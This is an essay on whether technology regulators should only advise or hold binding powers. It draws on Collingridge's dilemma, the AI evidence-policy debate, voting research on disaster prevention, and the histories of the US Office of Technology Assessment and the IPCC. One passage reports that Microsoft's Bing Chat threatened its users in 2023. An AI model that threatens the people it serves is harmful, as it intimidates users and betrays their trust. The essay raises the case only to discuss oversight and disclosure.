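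The calculation assumes that people learn as much under the temporary rule as they would without it. This is doubtful if the rule bans the technology and experience is the only way to learn about it. But some risks can be studied during a pause. Parson describes how, in the early 1970s, biologists halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The research resumed with tighter laboratory safety after experts had assessed the danger. The US government later stopped funding experiments that could make lethal influenza viruses easier to transmit, again while experts assessed them. Parson hesitates to call such cases successes. Nothing terrible followed the DNA experiments, but so little was known beforehand that the scientists may have been lucky.

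### Whether advisers can find out in time

An advisory body learns what companies are willing to show it. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A body with step 2 powers could have asked for a report but not required one. The documents it wants might also not exist. The paper quotes legal advice that warns companies against putting product dangers in writing, in case an opposing lawyer later shows the document to a jury.

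Expert advice can also be wrong. Collingridge used another case to show what can happen when a few experts dominate a field. The findings of Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge also worried that funding favours experts who agree with powerful interests, and that official secrecy shields important claims from criticism. A government can guard against some of this by paying for rival research and publishing the results, neither of which requires binding powers.

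Other gaps in knowledge would remain even if every company cooperated. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before the launch that destroyed it, and that the successes encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. A short run of safe tests reveals little about a rare failure. Parson adds that the effects of a versatile technology such as the smartphone depend on how people choose to use it. Advisers can learn about those effects only after many people are using the technology, and by then its makers and users have an interest in keeping it as it is.

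The record on adding power later is mixed. For familiar kinds of pollution, Parson finds that regulators usually fail once or twice but then catch up. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before the government made manufacturers clean them up. He says this counts as success only if nature does not collapse suddenly in the meantime. He is more worried about technologies that spread beyond anyone's control, such as gene-editing kits that hobbyists could already buy for about $200. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) gives the example of large quantum computers, which could break current security systems by doing what they are built to do. Being ready to adapt later would not fully remove that risk.

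Political delay changes the worked example as well. Let *f* be the chance that lawmakers make no decision after the first period, either because the advisers learned too little or because the legislature is deadlocked. If lawmakers had waited, no rule arrives and the whole harm of 100 occurs whenever the technology is dangerous. If they had passed the temporary rule, it stays in force even when the technology is safe. With *L* at 0.1, the expected costs become:

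- waiting: 6.6 + 23.4*f*
- temporary rule: 11.6 + 8.4*f*

The two are equal when *f* is one third. Above that, the temporary rule leads to smaller losses, even though only a tenth of the harm is locked in during the first period, because indecision does more damage when the default is no protection. A legislature can lower *f* by agreeing in advance on a trigger that brings powers into force, but an advisory body founded without such a trigger relies on a future majority to act.

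### What Collingridge recommended

Collingridge thought the dilemma could be escaped, and much of his book is about how. In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) identify three assumptions behind it, about timing, about knowledge and about who has the power to change a technology. They note that Collingridge never defines "early" or "late" very precisely, and that he later criticises the dilemma himself.

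Collingridge's main advice was to make decisions that people can correct. A decision is easy to correct when its makers discover a mistake quickly and the remedy is cheap, which depends largely on the technology chosen. Many small power plants are easier to change than a few huge ones, because less money is sunk in each and people can replace them one at a time. He studied high-rise housing, nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the space shuttle, looking for warning signs such as long construction times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. When the cost of correcting a mistake was unknown, he preferred options with low fixed costs. He also wanted society to keep several technologies available so that it did not depend on one.

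All of this is compatible with giving a regulator binding powers, which a government might need to keep a technology flexible, for example by stopping a company from making itself impossible to replace. Collingridge wrote that learning by trial and error requires different interest groups to share power, "each having a veto", which is much stronger than a right to give advice. But his preference for small steps counts against a sweeping early law that would be hard to repeal. The temporary rule in the example is closer to his position than either a permanent rule or a body that can only recommend.

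Collingridge's standards could be too demanding. Liebert and Schmidt suspect that if people took them seriously, they might stop developing new technologies altogether. Genus and Stirling are concerned instead that small, reversible steps may be too slow for a problem like climate change.

Genus and Stirling also think that writers on responsible innovation, a field that studies how to guide research towards socially desirable ends, often cite the dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. These writers tend to use it as a reason for researchers to reflect early on their work and consult the public. They pay less attention to his arguments about who holds power over a technology and who can hold them to account.

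In a neglected argument that bears directly on advising first, Collingridge rejected the idea that a decision is rational only if its makers can fully justify it. He thought people are bound to make mistakes, so they should judge a decision partly by how easily they can reverse it. Genus and Stirling see the view he rejected in modern appeals to "sound science" and "evidence based decision-making". If he was right, a lack of conclusive evidence is a reason to choose reversible measures, which may include rules.

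### How much evidence AI rules need

The same disagreement is now a central one in AI policy. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, written the same year by Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, argued that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy".

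Elected officials have reasoned in the same way. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models. They allowed that the risks might justify the precaution but wrote that "current evidence suggests otherwise". Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill, also cited the need for evidence. Lofgren and Newsom were objecting to a particular bill, but the same reasoning could equally well explain why an AI safety institute should lack binding powers.

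Casper and colleagues reply that a shortage of evidence is a reason to pass some kinds of rules sooner. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the label is process regulation. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to hasten process rules, because these produce the missing knowledge.

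They propose fifteen goals, the first of which is a government institute that researches risks and evaluates systems. Others would require developers to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, document their security and shutdown procedures, and report serious incidents. By their count, as of February 2025, Britain and Canada had each created an institute but had not met any of the other goals, even in part. The European Union had met nine in full and five in part. Many of the goals would require step 4 powers.

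Casper and colleagues answer the objection that this would burden developers by saying that the leading companies have already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list. They call the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible". That is plausible for a company that spends billions on training models, but they don't estimate the costs, and a smaller developer might find them harder to bear. Critics also fear that reporting duties will lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that stricter regulation was necessary, and that a democracy should not be protected from such information.

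Casper and colleagues' historical argument is weaker. They print unattributed extracts from a 1965 statement on tobacco, a 1990 statement on climate change and the Lofgren letter, and invite readers to guess which is which. The three are hard to tell apart, which shows that an industry can use calls for more evidence to delay regulation. But people would make the same calls about a danger that later proved imaginary, and the comparison includes no such cases. Casper and colleagues also report that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had business affiliations that it did not disclose. This is a reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

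The two sides are closer than their dispute suggests. Bommasani and colleagues had called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, but had not said how regulators should bring them about. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), all seventeen authors and three others argued that policy should help to generate evidence as well as respond to it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise concluded that carefully designed policy can speed up scientific understanding. On this view, a government can reasonably require information before it knows enough to restrict anything, which undermines the case for a body that can only request information.

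When to restrict AI itself remains in dispute. The California report quotes an international scientific assessment that described an "evidence dilemma," in which early measures may prove unnecessary, but waiting could make mitigation impossible if AI capabilities leap ahead suddenly. The worked example suggests how much evidence is enough. If *p* is the probability of harm and *L* is the share of that harm that nobody could prevent later, waiting leads to an expected loss of 100 × *p* × *L*, while the temporary rule causes a loss of 8 in the first period. The loss from regulating later is the same for both. The temporary rule is therefore better whenever *p* × *L* is greater than 0.08. If waiting would lock in four fifths of the harm, the rule is justified once the chance of harm exceeds 10%. If waiting would lock in only a tenth, the chance must exceed 80%. A single high standard of evidence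 for every risk would therefore be too strict for harms that arrive quickly.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to putting any number on *p* for the most extreme risks. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024) they wrote that there is no past data for calibrating such predictions. They also rejected the precautionary principle, the view that serious possible harm can justify protection before the evidence is conclusive, and favoured policies that do not commit governments to one forecast. If they are right about the numbers, nobody can use the formula to justify a restriction, or to justify waiting, which is the better choice only if *p* × *L* is small.

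People will also disagree about whose evidence to trust. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence cited in comments on US agencies' AI policies, distinguishes "issue advocates", who use evidence to narrow the choice towards a policy they already favour, from "honest brokers", who use it to widen the choice. An AI safety institute could be an honest broker, and its lack of regulatory power might help companies and campaigners to trust it. It would still need enough access to check what they told it.

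## Voting data and experiments on whether prevention is rewarded

Legislators may also settle for an advisory body because voters give them no credit for a disaster that never happens. Researchers have tested this idea mainly on floods, storms and earthquakes, where they can compare election results with government spending both before and after the disaster.

### Relief won votes and preparedness did not

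Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined records of votes, disaster damage, and federal spending on relief and preparedness for more than 3,100 US counties. They covered the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and counted spending in the three years before each. Relief was mostly direct payments after a disaster, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness included flood control, firefighter training and planning for hurricanes.

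A county on a stormy coast gets more relief than an inland one and may vote differently for unrelated reasons. Healy and Malhotra therefore compared each county with itself over time, after removing the national swing in each election. In simplified form, their main estimate was:

vote share of the president's party = 0.454 × *R* − 0.136 × *P* + other factors

Here *R* is the natural logarithm of one plus relief spending per resident in dollars, and *P* is the same for preparedness. The other factors include the damage and the party's previous result in the county. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per resident increases *R* by about 1.7, which gives the president's party another 0.77 percentage points. By this estimate, the party gained one vote for about every $27,000 of relief.

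The estimate for preparedness is negative but not statistically distinguishable from zero. Its standard error is 0.104, giving a 95% confidence interval of about −0.34 to +0.07, so any reward is probably very small.

Federal spending largely fit these incentives. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, although preparedness seems to have saved more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra found that 1% more preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%, or $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 within one cycle. Including later years, with a 4% interest rate and 6% annual depreciation, they estimated total savings of about $15 per dollar.

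The standard error implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the saving within one cycle, though even the low end covers the cost. The estimate is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, so an additional project might be worth less.

Another weakness of the relief estimate is that governments do not hand out relief at random. Counties where the president's party had done one percentage point better at the previous election received 1.8% more relief. Healy and Malhotra controlled for that previous result, but if administrations send aid to places where support for them is already growing, they would have gained part of the extra vote without the aid. This problem is less likely to affect the preparedness result, because preparedness spending did not vary with earlier votes.

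Later research supports the finding that voters watch what officials do after a disaster. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punish incumbents for severe weather damage but respond far more strongly to how officials deal with it. *The Politics of Disaster Relief*, a review of dozens of studies, concludes that citizens tend to reward relief spending regardless of how well the government had prepared.

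### Whether the voters were short-sighted

Healy and Malhotra's own tests count against the explanation in their title, that voters are myopic. Short-sighted voters should respond most to spending just before an election, yet spending in the final year had about the same effect as spending over three years. Projects that started and finished within one term did not win votes either, which is evidence against the idea that presidents get no credit because the benefits arrive after they leave office. Larger projects did no better than small ones.

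Relief won votes when it went directly to recipients such as individuals and small businesses, but there was no detectable gain in votes from relief that communities shared, such as grants for clearing debris. A safety agency also provides a shared benefit, so it might earn its founders few votes even if the public were patient and the benefit came at once.

In a 2021 survey for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), 69% of American adults said the government should give prevention priority over relief, and 20% preferred relief. This challenges the idea that the public does not want prevention. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. By a second survey in 2023, support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points as concern about Covid faded, but the preference for prevention over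 relief remained strong. The surveys covered 2,932 and 2,104 adults respectively, in weighted samples that were not random.

Gilens and his colleagues also asked each respondent to rate four versions of an imaginary governor seeking re-election. The governor either had or had not increased spending, on either prevention or relief. Governors who spent more had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Spending more on prevention improved the governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Increased prevention spending raised the share of respondents who would "definitely vote for" the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

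The two studies are compatible if voters support prevention but rarely hear about it. Survey respondents knew exactly what the governor had done, whereas levees that hold seldom make the news. Politicians may also misjudge the public. Gilens and colleagues cite work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Politicians who believe this have little reason to publicize preventive projects such as flood walls.

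Real votes offer some support for the surveys. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures devoted to preparing for natural disasters to a popular vote, and voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period. But with only 11 measures, one more defeat would have put the approval rate below 75%. Some of the votes also took place soon after a disaster.

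In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says officials should feel "emboldened" to invest in prevention. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because a real governor would first have to get voters to notice the spending while opponents called it a waste of money.

### Why rational voters might punish prevention

Voters who know about prevention spending and care about the future could still vote against the politician responsible for it. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a mathematical model in which voters do not know politicians' motives. Prevention costs money now and promises benefits later, so voters cannot tell whether a politician who spends heavily on it is protecting the public or rewarding friends in the construction business. In the model, fully rational voters know that incumbents spend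 too little on prevention but re-elect them at very high rates, and would punish any who spent more.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 20 of every 100 politicians are self-serving. In a given term, 60% of the self-serving ones would spend heavily on prevention, but only 10% of the honest ones would, because good projects are rare. That makes 20 heavy spenders, of whom 12 (60%) are self-serving. Of the other 80 politicians, 8 (10%) are self-serving. A challenger picked at random from the same 100 has a 20% chance of being self-serving, so voters who want honest government should replace a politician who spends heavily on prevention and keep one who does not.

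Honest politicians who foresee this will drop some worthwhile projects. If half of the 8 honest spenders decide not to spend, the chance that a spender is self-serving rises to 75%, which gives voters even more reason for suspicion. The example assumes that self-serving politicians don't change their behaviour, though in reality they might also hold back to keep their seats.

In a related model, *To Act or not to Act?* (2020), voters are unsure whether the incumbent is competent. The incumbent loses office if a disaster strikes, but voters may also punish precautions they later judge unnecessary. An incumbent who prevents a disaster may therefore be punished for it, because successful prevention can look the same afterwards as a false alarm.

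An independent audit of prevention spending could win the support of distrustful voters, who may value the benefit fully but doubt that the money will produce it. It would not sway short-sighted voters, who give little weight to a benefit 20 years away. Healy and Malhotra's county data cannot separate distrust from ignorance of the spending, since either could leave the spending with no effect on votes.

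### The levee game

In *Who Do You Trust?* (2023), Andrews, Delton and Kline used a game with real money to test whether people notice when a leader can profit from prevention. They ran it online with American adults and in a laboratory with students. Their book *Climate Games* (2024) describes the game in detail.

Four citizens each started with 135 tokens, worth up to $1.35 online and $27 in the laboratory. A flood would wipe out everything they had unless they jointly paid for a levee. The levee cost 80, 160, 240, 320 or 400 tokens, but the citizens did not know which. A fifth player, the leader, knew the true cost and sent the citizens a message about it, which could be a lie. Each citizen then guessed the true cost and decided how much to contribute, without consulting the others.

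In the control version, the leader kept 75 tokens if the citizens built the levee. The leader could earn nothing more, and so had no reason to lie. In the other version, the leader also took a quarter of anything the citizens paid above the true cost. If they paid 100 tokens for a levee that cost 80, the leader gained an extra 5. A selfish leader would always claim that the levee cost 400.

The citizens did respond to this incentive. When leaders said the cost was 400, 32% of citizens believed them in the control version, compared with 20% when the leader could profit. The share who contributed at least their part of the 400 tokens fell from 61% to 51%. The difference appeared only when leaders claimed one of the two highest costs, where citizens had reason to be suspicious.

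This supports the assumption that people judge prevention partly by what their leaders stand to gain, but the effect was modest. About half of the citizens paid their full share of the highest price even when the leader had an obvious reason to exaggerate. In the control version, where the leader had nothing to gain by lying, 68% still disbelieved a leader who claimed the highest cost. Other evidence also counts against distrust as the main obstacle. When Gilens and his colleagues offered possible corruption as a reason to prefer relief, respondents found it less persuasive than several other reasons.

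In UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*, Andrews suggests that governments could win support by committing prevention money to specific uses in advance. She cites an Oklahoma mayor who asked for disaster prevention funds with few details about how he would spend them, then embezzled $4 million.

Frightening people about a disaster may also lead them to assume that preventing it is expensive. In another game in *Climate Games*, the experimenters told players how much they would lose if disaster struck but not how much prevention would cost, and explained that the two amounts were unrelated. Players facing a larger loss still guessed that prevention would cost more. They also contributed more, so the mistake did not discourage them in the game, but Andrews and colleagues worry that people who hear apocalyptic warnings about climate change may decide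 that it is too expensive to stop.

### From agreement to votes on AI

A pollster who asks whether the government should make AI companies test their models before release measures agreement. A legislator deciding how to vote on an AI bill also needs to know how many people would change their own votes because of it.

Public support for a preventive measure and the priority people give it can differ greatly, as they did in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in 2005. Malhotra reports in Good Authority, a political science publication, that 30% of residents in late 2006 named repairing the levees, pumps and flood walls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. In 2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as a top concern. The questions were worded differently, so the true fall may have been smaller, and residents may have worried less because of repairs. But it is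 unlikely that many of them had come to oppose levees.

A legislator could lose votes by backing a popular AI rule. Suppose 75% of voters favour mandatory testing and 25% oppose it, but only 1% of supporters would switch their vote over the issue, compared with 6% of opponents. A legislator who backs the rule gains 0.75% of the electorate and loses 1.5%. Organised companies, which Olson and Wilson expected to dominate such disputes, could increase the loss by paying for advertisements against the legislator.

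For the same reason, the results of the US midterm elections in November 2026 cannot by themselves show whether the issue of AI changed how people voted. A candidate who promised to regulate AI may have won because of the economy or party loyalty. Better evidence would come from interviewing the same voters before and after the campaign, or from comparing candidates of the same party who took different positions on AI in similar districts.

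Support for a regulator may also differ from support for spending on disasters. Voters might back a testing rule for AI more readily than a levee, because AI companies rather than taxpayers would bear most of the immediate cost. But Gailmard and Patty's argument could apply to power as well as money. Voters who suspect that officials will use a licensing system to favour certain companies might prefer a body that can only advise, because it has less power to abuse. Allowing appeals and publishing the reasons for decisions could then increase support for binding powers, even though industry often demands such procedures to weaken an agency.

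None of these studies directly measures whether voters would reward a politician for giving an agency binding powers. Researchers could adapt Gilens and his colleagues' experiment to find out. They would describe a governor who had created an AI agency, randomly vary whether the agency could advise, inspect or forbid, and tell respondents what each version would cost and who would pay.

Some governments might prepare for disasters even if voters were indifferent. *Shocks and Politics* (Bussell 2025) argues that governments prepare for natural hazards when their ruling elites are motivated and the state is capable. However, those elites are motivated partly by past exposure to hazards, and a country facing a new kind of disaster has no past exposure to it.

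## The history of the Office of Technology Assessment

Several surviving drafts of the law that created the OTA show which powers its sponsors wanted and which they lost. The sponsors asked for an office whose experts could demand evidence, but never for power over companies. Congress gave the power to demand evidence to its own members instead.

### Early warning and independent advice

In the early 1960s, members of Congress complained that they had to take the executive branch's scientific claims on trust. George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, said in 1963, "We are not the rubber stamps of the administrative branch of government." That August, Senator Edward Bartlett proposed a Congressional Office of Science and Technology. He pointed out that committees often relied on testimony from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. His bill never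 reached the Senate floor.

The idea of an early warning came a little later, from a House subcommittee under Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat. Its October 1966 report was the first to use the term "technology assessment", according to a legislative history prepared for the U.S. Congress in 1972. The report listed toxic pesticides, radioactive waste, unemployment and electronic snooping among technology's dangers, and concluded that Congress needed an "early warning" system for both good and bad effects.

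*New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) finds that Congress created the OTA more because it wanted advice independent of the executive than because it wanted to control technology's harms. Congress was then fighting President Nixon's administration over a supersonic airliner and an anti-ballistic missile system. According to *Assessing Technology for Policy Makers* (Kellman, 1974), each side in these disputes brought in more and more experts, and members of Congress had to judge between them without expertise of their own. Charles Mosher, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

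This emphasis was partly tactical. By 1970, critics were calling technology assessment "technology arrestment" and "technology harassment", and Kunkle shows that its supporters responded by talking more about information and less about managing technology. But the demand for independent advice was not only tactical, because Miller and Bartlett had made their complaints three years before Daddario's subcommittee came up with the idea of technology assessment.

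### What Congress removed from the drafts

Daddario introduced his first bill in March 1967. It proposed a five-member board, chosen entirely by the president, to supply technical information to both Congress and the executive. After that bill failed, each new version changed who would control the office. The figures below come mainly from the Office of Technology Assessment's *Public Participation and Technology Assessment*, a survey of the legislative history.

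| Version | Members of Congress on the board | Public members chosen by the president | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1967 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Early 1970 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| July 1970 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| August 1971 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Passed by the House, February 1972 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Final act, October 1972 | 12 | 0 | 1, without a vote |

The officials in the 1970 and 1971 bills were the heads of Congress's auditing agency and research service and, from July 1970, the OTA's own director. Of these officials, only the director remained in the final act.

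The bill that the House science committee approved in September 1970 would have let the OTA hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and the 1971 version kept both powers. These would have put the OTA itself on step 4, with information powers, although the committee insisted that the office's functions were not "functions of control".

When the House debated the bill in February 1972, Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected that the president would control the board. The president would choose the four public members and, Brooks argued, had influence over the two officials from the other congressional agencies. Those six could pick the director, giving the president a majority of seven to four. Brooks's amendment put only members of Congress on the board. It also removed the office's power to issue subpoenas and hold hearings, and the director's power to start studies. The House adopted the amendment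 by 29 to 19 and then passed the bill by 256 to 118. Democrats voted 180 to 39 in favour, and Republicans split 76 to 79.

Kunkle takes Brooks's speech as a sign that the bill would have failed if members had not seen it as a way to strengthen Congress against the president. This is plausible, but the House never took a final vote on the unamended bill, and only 48 members voted on the amendment.

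The Senate restored some of what Brooks had removed. It gave the board subpoena power, let the director start studies in consultation with the board, and created an advisory council that included ten outside experts. It also gave the two parties equal numbers of seats on the board. The House bill had said that the office's reports "shall be made freely available to the public", with limited exceptions, but the Senate weakened this provision, and the final act said only that they "may be" made available.

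### How the office worked

Congress was slow to fund its new office. In November 1973 the OTA received its first $2 million, about half of what it had requested. Daddario, who had left the House, became its first director.

A study usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee. The board chose which requests to accept. The staff then assembled a panel of outside specialists and hired contractors for much of the research. Kellman reports that the office initially expected to do only about a quarter of its projects itself. The staff checked the contractors' work and wrote the report, and the board decided how to present the results to the committee. Studies later took 18 months on average and could run to hundreds of pages.

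The office's reports usually set out several policies and their likely effects without recommending one. Members of Congress often preferred this, because they could use the analysis without accepting someone else's judgement about what mattered most. This approach also kept the office from seeming to make policy. At the first joint meeting of the board and its advisory council, Mosher warned that Congress "would immediately rebel" at any sign that the office was doing so.

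The first study shows how little influence the outside experts had. Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the board, wanted a report on generic drugs to help his own subcommittee settle a dispute between manufacturers and government experts. The plan had been to consult the advisory council before approving studies, but the council was not due to meet for another month and the board went ahead without it. The council's chairman, Harold Brown, resigned in 1975 after the board had sidelined the council.

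### What its reports changed

The clearest case of the OTA influencing a law concerns Medicare. The OTA studied whether the programme should pay for pneumonia vaccines and for Pap smears, which screen for cervical cancer, and found that both would save it money. Congress passed both proposals. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, cited both examples in a speech during the 1995 debate on closing the OTA. *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (Graves and Schuman, 2020) quotes the speech at length. Grassley sat on the OTA's board and was trying to save it, so he had a reason to exaggerate its influence, but the laws are on record and did what the studies supported.

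He also said an OTA study of the Social Security Administration's plan to buy computers saved $368 million, about 17 times the office's largest annual budget. He said the OTA's warnings about the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a government venture to make substitutes for oil, "helped to secure" savings of $60 billion. This figure, his biggest, is harder to accept because falling oil prices had also weakened the case for synthetic fuel, and nobody can say how much of the saving was due to the OTA.

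A 1984 OTA study of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the country from ballistic missiles, had no comparable effect. The study cast doubt on whether the system would work as claimed. The administration carried on with the programme and accused the OTA of revealing defence secrets, a charge that Kunkle says did not hold up. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan, as the Congressional Research Service recounts. Three analysts whom the OTA's director chose to review the study praised it, though Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defence. The administration knowingly rejected the study's advice, as it was free to do.

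The OTA's analysis seems to have had the most effect where few people had a strong reason to resist it. Paying for a vaccine that saves money has few opponents, but the missile shield was a president's favourite project, so Congress had more to give up by following the advice.

### The closure in 1995

By 1995 the OTA had produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other publications. Its annual budget was about $22 million. The law limited it to 143 permanent staff, and contractors brought the total to around 200. Republicans had just won control of the House for the first time in 40 years, after promising to cut waste and reduce committee staff by a third. Congress gave the OTA $3.6 million to close down, and its funding ended in February 1996.

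Graves and Schuman argue that the OTA's closure was mainly symbolic. The new House leaders wanted to abolish one of Congress's own agencies first to gain the moral authority to make deeper cuts in the executive branch. The OTA accounted for less than 1% of the legislative budget, so closing it could save little. The best evidence for this account is the testimony of David Mason of the Heritage Foundation, who wanted the office closed. He told a House committee that the OTA did "good work and useful work" but that abolishing it would make cuts elsewhere easier to defend. Some Democrats also supported closure to save money, including Senator Harry Reid, who called the OTA "a luxury".

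Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the bill in the House, said the OTA should close because the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditing agency, could do the same work. But Congress was cutting those agencies too. Between 1994 and 1996, the GAO lost about 20% of its staff and the research service about 13%. The House voted to move the OTA's functions to the research service and keep about 140 of the OTA's 190 jobs. The Senate appropriations committee objected that a merger would harm the research service, and the plan failed.

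Congress's later actions also count against the claim of duplication. In 2001 it told the GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment, which examined the use of biometrics, such as fingerprints, for border control. The GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, produced 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, with plans to grow from 49 analysts to 140. Other agencies therefore needed new money and instructions from Congress before they did the work, though Packard could have replied that he had only said they were able to do it.

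Slowness was a more serious complaint. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that reports too often arrived after Congress had made its decision. Republicans also remembered the missile defence study and suspected the office of a liberal bias. Both complaints were too old to explain the timing of the closure very well. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser passed on colleagues' accusations that OTA reports were mediocre and ended up gathering dust in a warehouse, and the appropriations committee asked about delays. The missile defence dispute began in 1984. Congress still increased the office's budget through the 1980s. It closed the OTA in 1995 because the new majority wanted a symbolic cut, and the complaints probably helped the majority choose that office.

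### Whether Congress refused it binding powers

No draft bill from 1967 to 1972 would have allowed the OTA to license or forbid a technology, or to fine anyone. But in 1969 a National Academy of Sciences panel advising Daddario's subcommittee noted the "current popularity" of separate proposals for an environmental agency that could forbid any technology it judged too harmful.

The panel firmly opposed binding powers, arguing in *Approaches and Recommendations*, a chapter of its National Academies Press report, that political pressure would soon corrupt an agency with so much authority. Choosing between technologies means choosing between competing interests, which the panel thought was a job for elected politicians and for regulators with narrow responsibilities. It also thought that an assessor with the power to approve projects would lose its claim to be objective, and that companies would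 not cooperate with a body that treated them as suspects. The panel therefore wanted a new assessment body to be able "to study and to recommend but not to act". It did want the body's congressional branch to have subpoena power, but over government agencies.

The panel gave "the inadequacies of our knowledge" as one reason for a modest beginning. But its main arguments were about neutrality and democratic control, and they would apply even if experts could predict a technology's effects perfectly.

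Organised opposition is harder to find in the drafts. Some industry leaders feared regulation, and in 1970 the economist Larry Ruff told Daddario's subcommittee that society was too complex for any committee to assess technology's effects. He preferred to charge polluters a fee. Daddario replied that another form of regulation was "exactly what we do not intend to do". He had already described technology assessment as "a form of policy research" in 1967, so he was not retreating from regulation in response to Ruff. Daddario may have left regulation out from the start because he expected it to fail, but nothing in the record shows that he wanted it.

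The OTA's loss of subpoena power does not fit Moe's argument that opponents weaken the agencies they cannot prevent, because Brooks was worried about the president rather than the costs to industry. Congress was willing to regulate companies in this period, as the workplace safety law of 1970 shows, but it would not let its own expert advisers act independently of its members. The OTA counts as an anticipatory body that only advised, but not as a case of lawmakers refusing a proposal for binding powers.

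### Whether weakness protected the office

Russell Peterson, the OTA's second director and a former governor of Delaware, drew up the office's own list of priorities, from space technology to the effects of technology on jobs and inflation. The board resented this independence, and he left after about a year. His successor, John Gibbons, took over in 1979, when many insiders thought the office had one last chance. Gibbons surveyed committees about what they needed, avoided making recommendations and stayed for 14 years.

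Kunkle's encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment* argues that the OTA's caution led to its end. Because the office only supplied information, it looked much like the Congressional Research Service, and its supporters struggled to explain why Congress needed both. In 1970 the head of the research service had cited his staff's lack of experience in defending controversial studies in public as a reason to keep the two separate. That reason carried less weight once the OTA was avoiding controversy too.

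Kunkle is probably right that caution made the OTA look replaceable, but a bolder office might well have closed in 1979. The Congressional Research Service survived 1995 even though it had no more power over anyone than the OTA had. One important difference was that any member of Congress could ask the research service for help, whereas OTA studies went mainly to committees, which were losing staff and money themselves. Grassley and Ted Stevens, two Republican senators who defended the OTA in 1995, had both served on its board.

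## The history of the IPCC compared with the ozone treaty

Governments created the IPCC in 1988 partly because the scientists already advising on climate change answered to no government. A year earlier, states had signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that obliges them to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) ran the ozone negotiations and co-founded the IPCC, so within a few years it helped to produce both a treaty with binding limits and a body that advises governments.

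### Why governments wanted their own assessor

In 1985 an international group of scientists met in Villach, Austria, as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. They concluded that the global temperature would rise more in the first half of the 21st century than ever before in human history. Mostafa Tolba, the director of UNEP, thought their findings justified a climate treaty. He had just guided the Vienna Convention to completion, an ozone treaty that committed states to cooperate but set no limits on chemicals. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) describes two responses to Villach.

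UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the International Council of Scientific Unions set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases in July 1986. Each sponsor chose two of the group's six members. The group had no duty to report to governments, or even to its sponsors' governing bodies. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist and a member, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle". A private foundation paid for two workshops in 1987, which ended with a proposal to limit warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala objects that deciding how much warming is tolerable was a value judgement that scientists were not qualified to make.

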